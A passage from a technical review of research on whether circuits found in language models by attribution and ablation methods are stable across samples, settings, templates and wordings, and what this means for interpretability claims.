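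| Task | Model | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.74 (0.24) | 0.64 (0.22) |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 (0.21) | 0.51 (0.18) | 0.85 (0.17) |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.86 (0.15) | 0.88 (0.16) |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 (0.69) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.74 (0.18) |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.03) | 0.89 (0.01) |
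| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 (0.80) | 0.80 (0.77) | not run |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 (0.75) | 0.77 (0.74) | not run |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 (0.08) | 1.00 (0.06) | not run |
| Average | | 0.561 (0.440) | 0.790 (0.300) | 0.799 (0.150) |

Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.561 share about 72 per cent of their connections. That index is well below 0.8, the level that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as a sign of stability.

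The averages in the last row cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts. Without that task, the average Jaccard index is about 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for fresh datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. The average circuit error for fresh datasets changes more, falling from 0.300 to 0.16, close to the 0.15 for paraphrases. Most of the gap between those two errors in the last row therefore comes from the subject-verb agreement task.

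The bootstrap gave much less stable circuits than fresh datasets did, which is also odd, because in theory a bootstrap sample should vary about as much as a new sample of the same size. On IOI, the error in Llama-3.2-1B was 0.66 with bootstrap samples and 0.15 with fresh datasets. Repeating some prompts is unlikely to quadruple the error, which suggests that something else differed between the two experiments. They may have used different prompts, since Méloux and colleagues used both an existing dataset and a program that generates new sentences for IOI and the later-year task. The existing datasets, from Hanna and colleagues, have 1,000 sentences per task. For subject-verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues used 2,000 sentences, but Méloux and colleagues generated their own, simpler prompts of the form "The worker". Méloux and colleagues do not state how many prompts each sample contained.

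Circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small. On IOI with bootstrap samples, the Jaccard index was 0.39 and 0.34 in the two Llama models and 0.67 in GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues warn that circuit discovery may therefore be less reliable in the larger models that researchers most want to understand. Instruction tuning made no systematic difference.

I would be cautious about the comparison because many of these circuits are tiny and some don't work. The search starts with the 30 highest-scoring connections and adds more until some of them form a path from input to output. It drops connections that lead nowhere and doesn't require the resulting circuit to behave like the model. For GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, it returned a single connection, so the perfect score of 1.00 is not very informative. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, it returned seven connections on the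 original dataset. Two seven-connection circuits that share five connections have a Jaccard index of only 5/9, or 0.56. With bootstrap samples, the Llama circuits also disagreed with the full model on two-thirds of the prompts. The figures are good evidence that this search is unstable, but they provide little evidence about the stability of circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour.

### Changing the settings on the same prompts

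Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and changed the search settings. They varied the gradient method, how scores were combined across prompts (sum or median), and the replacement values for ablation. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven combinations of settings gave circuits that sometimes barely overlapped. On the later-year task, the Jaccard index between the most central circuit and the one least like it was 0.086. The two circuits had 28 and 10 connections, so they shared only three. On IOI, the lowest value was 0.071, for circuits of six and nine connections that shared one.

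Despite this, the two later-year circuits were almost equally good, disagreeing with the full model on 19 and 20 per cent of prompts. Both IOI circuits did badly, each with an error of 69 per cent when ablation used values from the corrupted prompt.

Two circuits can have a low Jaccard index without contradicting each other if one is much larger than the other. In the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, one setting produced an IOI circuit of seven connections and another produced one of 448. Their Jaccard index was 0.016, the value that results if the larger circuit contains all seven connections of the smaller one. The index alone can't show whether a low value comes from a difference in how many connections were included or in which connections matter.

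In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied all the settings at once and collected 330 circuits. Of the model's 32,491 possible connections, only 464 appeared in any circuit. The most frequent, from MLP layer 10 to the logits, appeared in 91.5 per cent of the circuits, but only 94 connections appeared in at least 30 per cent. The searches therefore consistently excluded most of the model's connections, but varied in which few dozen of the remaining ones they kept.

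### Better estimates of each connection

If part of the instability comes from poor estimates, a better estimate should reduce it. Wu and colleagues replaced the EAP-IG score with conductance, in a method they call CEAP. EAP-IG averages the slopes along the path from the corrupted to the clean input, giving each slope the same weight. Conductance multiplies each slope by the distance the activation actually moved during that step:

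conductance = Σ slope at step k × (a at step k + 1 − a at step k).

A toy model shows why the weights matter. Its input x moves from 0 (corrupted) to 1 (clean), its activations are a = x² and b = x, and its output is a² + 0.9b. Resetting a to its corrupted value lowers the clean output by 1, and resetting b lowers it by 0.9, so a is slightly more important.

| Activation | True effect | EAP | EAP-IG | Conductance |
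|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| b | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The slope for a is 2a, which is small at first and steep at the end, and most of the change in a also comes late. EAP-IG gives the early, flat part too much weight and ranks b first. Plain EAP uses only the slope at the end, so its estimate is twice the true effect. Wu and colleagues proved that when the output is a sum of separate branches, as it is here, conductance always ranks activations correctly and EAP-IG's score does not always do so. The proof doesn't cover a whole transformer, because its components also take one another's outputs as input.

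To test whether conductance (CEAP) also gives more repeatable circuits, Wu and colleagues assembled about 10,000 prompts for each of three tasks: subject-verb agreement, IOI and the later-year task. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts, found a circuit from each, and calculated the Jaccard index for all six pairs of circuits. They did this separately for each template in four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. The CEAP circuits overlapped about as much as those found with EAP-IG, or more. The two methods' circuits had comparable unfaithfulness, which rules out that CEAP was more stable because it consistently chose irrelevant connections.

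Conductance helped in some settings but not in others, and the comparison used only six pairs, made from four circuits. A better estimate also can't remove the variation in the exact effects, which had a standard deviation of half their mean in the experiment by Méloux and colleagues.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) deals with near ties by leaving them out. Its method keeps a component only if the probability of selecting it is above a threshold, rather than filling a fixed quota. The paper cites the instability that Méloux and colleagues reported and gives a mean overlap of 0.973 between circuits from different random seeds across 100 image classes. Those circuits come from image classifiers, so the figure may not carry over to language models. The stability is also partly a result of the selection rule, since a circuit without doubtful components will repeat well even if some of the omitted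 ones matter.

### Different circuits that do the same job

A circuit that changes from sample to sample is a problem for anyone who wants to know which connections the model uses, but less of a problem for someone who wants a small part of the model that performs the task, as long as each version performs it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits with different connections also behave differently.

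Their main task is copying. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and it should continue with the target. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each word occurs in the model's training text, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each of these five conditions, they drew three independent sets of 1,500 sequences. In each set, they used 1,050 sequences to find circuits, 225 to choose the search threshold and 225 to test the circuits. They ran the search using ACDC with resampled values on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits in all.

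| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Accuracy on another draw ÷ accuracy on own draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.990 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.998 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 1.004 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 1.017 |

In the largest model, two circuits from the same band typically had a Jaccard index below 0.4, and only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three draws. Yet each circuit worked as well on another draw's test prompts as on its own. In every model above 70 million parameters, each circuit kept at least 80 per cent of the full model's accuracy, and all 75 did better than 100 random sets of connections of the same size.

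Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, by 0.013 to 0.032. The confidence intervals exclude zero, so word frequency does influence which connections the search selects. This does not establish that the model handles rare and common words differently, because connections selected for one band also raised accuracy on the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added the extra ones from a single band's circuit. In Pythia-1.4b, the extra connections raised accuracy by 0.76 on their own band and 0.73 on the others, while the same number of random connections raised it by 0.01. Across the five models, the average gain on other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the band that supplied the connections.

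They also took the model's internal state at the last position of a sequence in one band and patched it into a sequence in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the patched-in state at least 94 per cent of the time. Whether the two sequences came from the same band made almost no difference, with a gap of at most 0.004.

The circuits didn't transfer equally well in both directions, though. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1 per cent accuracy on common ones, but circuits found on common words reached only 71.7 per cent on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rarer words being larger and containing most of the connections in the circuits for common words. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, which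 supports their explanation. But someone who had found only the circuit for common words would still have overestimated how well it worked on rare ones.

### Could the tests have missed a real difference?

Failing to find different mechanisms is informative only if the tests can detect them. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt indicated which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy the word after it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the word's answer in a table it had memorised during training.

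Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads after the first layer broke the copying but left the memorised answers intact, and ablating the MLP layers did the reverse. These six models therefore had two mechanisms, as the researchers knew before they looked for any circuits. They then applied the same search and transfer tests as before:

| | Same rule, different draws | Different rules |
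|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy on the other prompts | 0.999 | 0.577 |

Circuits of these sizes would have a Jaccard index of 0.141 by chance, so the circuits for the two rules had little in common. Adding one rule's extra connections to the shared ones did not help with the other rule. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are clearly separate. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that the control is much less informative about mechanisms that partly share components in a large pretrained model.

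The tests could also have missed small differences. Depending on the model, the transfer test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an advantage on a circuit's own band (80 per cent power) only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. Adding draws would have required much more GPU time, as the 75 circuits already took about 736 hours.

The tests found an advantage near that limit. With resampled values, a band's extra connections helped their own band 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than they helped the others, and the difference was statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues think that resampling produced this difference, because it disappeared when they used zeros. But with zeros the three larger models could hardly perform the task, which left little to measure. With averages, the gap was about 7 points in two models but was not statistically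 significant in any of the five. A small specialisation for word frequency therefore remains possible, though a large one would be hard to reconcile with the transfer results.

On subject-verb agreement, a circuit's extra connections helped other bands 94 to 99 per cent as much as they helped the circuit's own band. Only Pythia-410m showed an advantage on the circuit's own band that remained significant after correction for testing five models, and that advantage was 1.9 points. With three draws of three bands, there were only 216 ways to relabel the circuits, so the test's p-value could not go below 1/216. A sign test on five prompts has the same kind of limit.

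### Connections the circuit does not include

The way researchers evaluate a circuit can also hide differences between circuits. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected connections carry clean values. In source-level evaluation, any component with at least one selected connection sends clean values along all its outgoing connections, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two methods on the connections common to all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4b, accuracy was about 0.12 with edge-level evaluation and about 0.97 with source-level evaluation. The increase was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

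Source-level evaluation would therefore have made an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect. It would also make two circuits look alike if they contained the same components connected differently. The increase in score varies with the task and the circuit, and it shouldn't be used as a general correction, since Miller and colleagues' tests of the IOI circuit found the opposite effect.

### Unstable structure and unstable function

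Hanna and colleagues argued in 2024 that measuring the overlap between circuits cannot replace measuring their faithfulness. EAP and EAP-IG both found circuits that shared many components with circuits found by direct intervention, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful on many tasks. Later results show that circuits with little overlap can perform equally well, and that circuits with high overlap can be unfaithful. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits with a Jaccard index below 0.4 copied words equally well. In Llama-3.2-1B, circuits for subject-verb agreement had a Jaccard index of 0.80 across fresh datasets, yet disagreed with the full model on 77 per cent of prompts. When Méloux and colleagues used strong random noise for ablation in GPT-2 small, the circuits likewise became more stable but performed poorly.

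The reassuring results of Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore don't refute the worrying ones of Méloux and colleagues. The Pythia circuits were interchangeable because each one worked, and they worked because ACDC kept hundreds or thousands of connections. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits of the same size, accuracy in Pythia-1.4b was 0.02, compared with 0.88 for ACDC. EAP-IG needed five times as many connections to recover half of the model's accuracy. When a search returns seven connections that reproduce only a third of the model's predictions, the circuit's inaccuracy is a more basic problem than its instability.

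For some purposes, the exact connections in a circuit hardly matter. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to build steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. With two different draws of examples, the circuits found in Gemma-2-2B had a Jaccard index of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The steering vectors were much more alike, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97 (1 means the same direction), and they changed the model's behaviour by nearly the same amount. Each vector averages over many features of the circuit, which plausibly explains why replacing a few of them has little effect. Two draws are too few to estimate the variation precisely.

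A single search is not enough to show that a particular connection matters. In the four larger Pythia models, 52 to 79 per cent of the connections were missing from at least one of the three circuits for the same band. Some of them may have contributed to the circuits that included them, but one search cannot distinguish these from connections selected by chance. By contrast, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed, on their own, at least 99 per cent of the accuracy gap between the fully shared core and the complete circuit.

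In the copying experiment, the words changed from draw to draw but the order of the parts stayed the same. Wu and colleagues likewise sampled each template separately. Their results show how circuits vary between samples of very similar prompts, which is a much easier test than rewording the task.

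## Do findings from a few sentence templates hold for other wordings?

Suppose a researcher measures a head's effect on 600 IOI prompts, 40 from each of 15 templates. Prompts from the same template differ only in the names, place and object, so the fortieth provides much less evidence than the first about how the head behaves in other sentences.

### How many prompts are 600 prompts worth?

Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average:

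n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where n is the total number of prompts, m the number per template and r the correlation between the scores of two prompts from the same template. The formula comes from the variance of an average. For n independent scores with variance s², that variance is s²/n. If each score also correlates with the m − 1 others from its template, the variance grows to s²(1 + (m − 1)r)/n.

With 40 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.5 between prompts from the same template, 600 prompts give about as much information as 600 / (1 + 39 × 0.5), or about 29, independent ones. If the model favours the right answer on 80 per cent of the prompts, the Wilson interval is 62 to 91 per cent with a sample size of 29, compared with 77 to 83 per cent if all 600 were independent.

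| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Effective size, r = 0.1 | Effective size, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 | 40 | 600 | 122 | 29 |
| 15 | 4,000 | 60,000 | 150 | 30 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 316 | 109 |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

The effective size cannot exceed the number of templates divided by r, however many names the researcher adds. If r is 0.5, 15 templates give an effective size of at most 30 prompts. Spreading the same 600 prompts over 60 templates almost quadruples the effective size. The value 0.5 is only an illustration, since the real correlation depends on the model and the score. Researchers can estimate it from any dataset that records which template each prompt came from.

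The correction applies only to claims that go beyond the templates in the dataset. A researcher making claims about only these 15 templates can treat the 600 prompts as 600 independent observations. For a claim about English in general, even an effective sample size of 29 is too high, because researchers write templates by hand rather than sampling them at random.

The psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake in 1973 in "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy". Psychologists at the time might compare how fast people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, average over the words, and run a significance test across the people. A significant result meant that new people would probably show the same difference on those 40 words. But the published conclusion was usually about nouns and verbs in general, which treats the words as a fixed and complete set when they are a sample. E. B. Coleman had made the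 same argument in 1964, but it had little effect.

Clark's remedy was to require that an effect generalize across words as well as people. He combined the test statistic computed over people, F₁, with the one computed over words, F₂, as F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂). The result is always below the smaller of the two, so testing many people cannot make up for testing few words. Most interpretability experiments study one model at a time, so the prompts are their only sample.

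### One faithful circuit for two different tasks

If templates differ only in how strongly they engage the same mechanism, a wider error bar is enough to account for the variation. But if the model uses different mechanisms for different templates, the average itself is misleading. Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed prompts from two tasks to test circuit discovery in the second situation.

Their four tasks were IOI, addition, sequence completion (continuing a repeated list of names) and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads, for instance, that box D holds the medicine and box C the rose, and should complete "Box D contains the" with "medicine". For each pair of tasks, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts from one task, on 600 from the other, and on 600 split evenly between the two. Each time, they kept the top 5 per cent of connections as the circuit. The table gives the faithfulness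 of three of these circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Tested on addition | Tested on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit does poorly on the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit built for that task. In GPT-2 small, the sequence-completion circuit scored −0.47 on IOI and the IOI circuit scored 0.24 on sequence completion, while the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both. The mixture does not have to be even, since the GPT-2 circuit reached 88 per cent of the dedicated IOI circuit's score when IOI prompts made up only 30 per cent of the data.

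The connections show that the search combined two mechanisms instead of finding a common one. In the mixed addition and entity-binding circuit, 28 per cent of the connections also appear in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit and 2 per cent in neither. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed one contains 43 per cent of the addition circuit's connections, yet it is still as faithful on addition. Five per cent of a model's roughly one million connections is about 50,000, which seems to leave plenty of room for two mechanisms.

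With plain EAP, the effect appeared in seven of nine task pairs. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so the search had effectively found a circuit for addition alone. When mixing does happen, it can't be detected from the faithfulness score, so a circuit that scores well on a dataset of 15 templates may be a single mechanism or several combined by averaging.

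### Circuits that fail on another version of the same task

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of the four tasks, for example IOI with three people instead of two, or "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. For each pair of variants that differed in one respect, they tested each variant's circuit on the other variant's prompts. They counted a transfer as failed if the transferred circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than resampling the test prompts could explain, typically about 6 percentage points.

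| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the circuit pairs transferred both ways. Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The overlap between circuits poorly predicted whether they transferred. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way.

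These totals are weaker evidence about wording than they seem. In 98 of the 136 pairs, the variants differ in how many boxes an entity-binding prompt lists or in which box it asks about. Only 15 pairs change just the phrasing, word order or punctuation. The pairs also aren't independent, since eight question positions produce 28 pairs in each of two models. The threshold for failure omits the variation that comes from finding a circuit again on new prompts of the same kind, because Rai and colleagues resampled the test prompts but kept each circuit fixed. Some of the narrower one-way failures might disappear under a stricter threshold, though a fall from 0.93 to 0.27 would still count as a failure.

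As a remedy, they propose clustering prompts by the attribution scores of their connections, then finding one circuit per cluster. In all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the clusters largely separated the two variants without using labels. The resulting circuits clearly divided the prompts between them in four of those seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping, so it detects the largest differences but misses most of the subtler ones.

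### Two groups of templates with almost nothing in common

Wu and colleagues compared templates more directly. They used their CEAP method to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts for a task, spread over its templates. They then measured the overlap between each pair of circuits with the Jaccard index, at the circuit size where average unfaithfulness fell below 0.2. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates split into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also varied by template on IOI and the later-year task, and in Pythia-160M.

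Circuits from single prompts are noisy, but noise would lower the overlap everywhere and would not sort 30 templates into two blocks. The templates suggest a possible reason for the split. In "The book from the shops", the verb has to agree with the first noun, so the model must carry that noun's number forward to the end of the text. In "The dogs that the boy", the next verb agrees with "boy", which is already the last word. Wu and colleagues' clean and corrupted prompts differ at the noun the verb agrees with, and patching finds only the components that process that difference. If the two groups of templates divide this way, the circuits differ because only one kind of sentence requires the model to move information between positions.

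Wu and colleagues conclude that, because people can phrase a task in endless ways, a circuit that covers the whole task may be impossible to find, and an intervention on a known circuit may not work as intended on an unfamiliar sentence. In one example, they patched a circuit taken from one prompt to encourage plural verbs in another, but the model shifted towards singular verbs instead.

However, an endless supply of templates does not imply an endless number of circuits. Thirty agreement templates fell into two main groups. If further templates mostly joined existing groups, a few circuits could cover most of what people write. These experiments use too few templates to show how fast the number of groups grows as templates are added.

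Wu and colleagues also found that the sparse models they tested still used different circuits for different templates. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had trained transformers in which most weights are zero, and reported smaller circuits for each task. This could be because sparsity forces a model to use one circuit for every template. Wu and colleagues checked this on two Python tasks: closing a string with the matching quotation mark, and telling what follows "else" from what follows "elif". The sparser the model, the more the circuits for different templates overlapped. But the overlap between the circuits for the two tasks also grew, by about as much as the overlap between templates in the quotation-mark task. A model with fewer working parts has to reuse them for everything, so the extra overlap isn't evidence that the templates' circuits had merged.

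### The same head, fed different signals

A circuit diagram shows which components are connected but not what passes between them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace both, using a single run of the model per prompt. Each attention head has a matrix that determines how strongly one token attends to another. Their method splits this matrix into separate directions and treats whatever an earlier component writes along one direction as a possible signal. It then removes signals, strongest first, until the head stops attending to the token in question. The removed signals become connections in the circuit, and the process repeats for the heads that wrote them.

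One study traced circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) prompts in 15 wordings, each with both orders of the names, and clustered the results. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clean clusters, one for each name order, with no clear division by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many small clusters that followed the wording. So the wordings might be nearly interchangeable in GPT-2 small but a serious source of variation in Pythia-160M, and a value of r estimated on GPT-2 small would be a poor guide to Pythia-160M.

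The two name orders share most of the circuit in GPT-2 small. The main difference is in the input to head 9.9, one of the name movers, where the signals for the two orders point in partly opposite directions. When the answer is the second name, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and head 9.9 responds to that mark. When the answer is the first name, that mark cannot identify it, and the head relies on vaguer signals about repeated or parallel structure.

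A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals. Only 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small, and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B, had a description that fitted their strongest examples reliably better than it fitted random text. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. The split by name order does not depend on them, and two other studies agree with it. Miller and colleagues found that the published IOI circuit scores better on one name order than the other. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, none of the seven IOI pairs in GPT-2 small, including the pair of name orders, transferred in both directions.

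Franco and colleagues ran the IOI task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese on the multilingual model mGPT. The circuits clustered first by name order, then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and language-family distance, but that figure is based on six language pairs.

### A circuit that succeeds where it should fail

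According to Wang and colleagues, the IOI circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts on which this procedure cannot work, in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They took a standard sentence about John and Mary at the store and inserted "Mary was happy" just before John gives someone a drink, so both names occur twice. A second variant also adds "Mary sat on a bench", which makes "Mary", the right answer, the most repeated name. They ran 200 prompts of each kind through GPT-2 small and through the published circuit with the rest of the model ablated.

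| Prompt | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model performs worse on the new prompts, as expected, but the circuit's performance barely changes. On the hardest prompts, the circuit's margin in favor of the right name is more than twice the full model's.

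Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The published circuit specifies token positions, and the heads that detect repeated names receive real information only from the second "John". Averages replace the information from every other position, including the repeats of "Mary". The circuit therefore has no information that "Mary" was repeated, and it always suppresses "John". In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names, but in the ablated circuit it attends mainly to "John". The ablation in effect supplies the circuit with the information that "John" is the wrong answer. This has no visible effect on standard prompts, where "John" is the only repeated name, so testing a thousand more of them would never have exposed the problem.

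To find out how the full model handles these sentences, they repeated Wang and colleagues' original search on the new prompts. They found the same 26 important heads, but the original circuit lacked connections from the extra mentions of "Mary". Adding these to the original 110 connections, 10 for the first variant and 20 for the second, makes the circuit worse at the task but closer to the model, with 77 and 79 per cent of the model's logit difference. The remaining gap of about a fifth is still unexplained.

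The choice of score matters here too. Nainani and colleagues state that GPT-2 small prefers the right name about 89 per cent of the time when "Mary" occurs twice. When two names' logits differ by 2.1, a softmax over them gives the higher-scoring name 89 per cent of the probability, so the figure seems to describe an average logit difference rather than the share of prompts the model got right. Rai and colleagues counted correct answers on very similar prompts, with an extra sentence in which Mary talks on the phone, and found that 68.4 per cent were correct.

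### The worst prompts within one template

Even a single template can hide differences, because some words in its slots behave differently from the rest. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the prompts where a published circuit differs most from the full model. They combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones, replaced all values outside the circuit with those from the corrupted prompt, and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's. They did this for three circuits, first with every possible pairing and then with only the closely matched pairs from the original datasets.

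| Circuit | All pairings: mean | All pairings: worst | Matched pairs: mean | Matched pairs: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

With matched pairs, the IOI circuit looks good on average, but its worst case is 15 standard deviations from the mean. It fails badly on some quite ordinary prompts. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and Jacob then gives someone a necklace. The model's top answer is "Stephen", but the circuit assigns high probability to "Jacob", resulting in a divergence of 7.07.

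The circuit did worst when the gift was a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Their breakdown by object supports the pattern, but the dataset has only eight objects, and some unromantic ones did badly too. Four of the ten worst cases among all pairings involve a basketball. The ten cases use only six different clean prompts, and in every one the right answer is a woman's name while the corrupted sentence contains only typical men's names. Gender could therefore explain some of the failures. Eight objects are too few to tell whether romance or gender is responsible, just as 15 templates are too few to represent English.

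The later-year circuit held up much better. Even on the ten prompt pairs where it did worst, its top answer matched the model's. These pairs were hard because the clean prompt has a late year such as 1694, which leaves few valid endings, while the corrupted prompt has a year ending in 01, which allows almost any.

Each prompt appears in 1,000 of the million pairings, so the effective sample size is smaller than a million. The two researchers treat the pairings as 1,000 independent samples when they calculate how reliable their upper limits are. They also found that a researcher needs 1,282 independent prompts to be 95 per cent confident that a sample's 96th percentile lies above the true 95th percentile. Most of the studies described so far use fewer prompts, and that calculation covers only new prompts from the same template.

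### Separate mechanisms, optional parts or an ill-defined task?

For IOI in GPT-2 small, the evidence favours one mechanism, with some parts that the model uses only for some sentences. Nainani and colleagues needed no new heads for sentences that contradict the published algorithm. Franco and colleagues found that the same name mover works in both name orders, but with different inputs. The most common result in Rai and colleagues' experiments, that a circuit transfers in only one direction, also fits. In Llama, a circuit found on sums of three numbers worked for sums of two, but a circuit found on sums of two failed for sums of three. This would happen if the model used everything for longer sums that it uses for shorter ones, plus something more. Rai and colleagues note that two distinct mechanisms with some shared parts could produce the same asymmetry.

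The case for separate mechanisms is strongest where neither circuit works on the other's prompts, which happened in 7 of 136 pairs. Four of the seven were in IOI, including the change from names to letters. Wu and colleagues' two groups of agreement templates may also use separate mechanisms, but the evidence for this is mainly about overlap. Low overlap does not establish that circuits work differently, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with few connections in common could do the same job equally well. However, an overlap close to zero is much harder to dismiss on these grounds than one of 0.4. Testing whether each group's circuit works on the other group's prompts would give stronger evidence than measuring overlap.

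Some of the disagreement comes from how the tasks are defined rather than from the model. "Subject-verb agreement" is a grammatical category that includes sentences in which the relevant noun is the last word and sentences in which it is several words back. Rai and colleagues' passive version of IOI reads "John was given drink by", where "Mary" is the giver and no longer an indirect object. A person would group these sentences together, but a model need not process them the same way. Wu and colleagues see the use of several circuits for one task as redundancy, which a more intelligent model would compress into a single algorithm. That criticism holds only if one algorithm could handle all the sentences that the separate circuits handle.

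Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Every task would then have one circuit by definition, so the definition is informative only if researchers can predict which circuit a new sentence will engage. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to do this yet. The boundaries between tasks would also depend on the method used to find circuits and on how much two circuits must overlap to count as the same.

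### Why paraphrases looked stable

Méloux and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict all this. When they paraphrased their prompts, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.80, compared with 0.56 for bootstrap samples. They explain this by saying that individual connections fluctuate with the sample, while the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes of wording. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier version of the same paper for the opposite claim, that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically.

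The answer depends partly on which tasks are tested. The paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement, where Wu and colleagues found the sharpest split.

The averaging could explain the rest of the difference, because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits that each came from a whole dataset, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits from single prompts. If a model used 100 connections for one wording and 100 different ones for another, and every dataset contained both wordings in equal numbers, every search would return roughly the same 200 connections. The Jaccard index between the datasets' circuits would then be close to 1, even though it would be 0 between the circuits found on each wording alone. Circuits from paraphrased datasets can therefore overlap heavily even if the model uses a different circuit for every wording, as long as each dataset contains a similar mix of wordings.

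## Do findings about one answer token carry over to the text a model writes?

Nearly all the experiments so far score only the model's choice of next token. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, observes that almost all mechanistic interpretability literature uses tasks with one-token answers. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, say the same of every existing circuit-discovery method, including their own, and add that no study has fully solved the problem of longer outputs.

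### Why the experiments stop after one token

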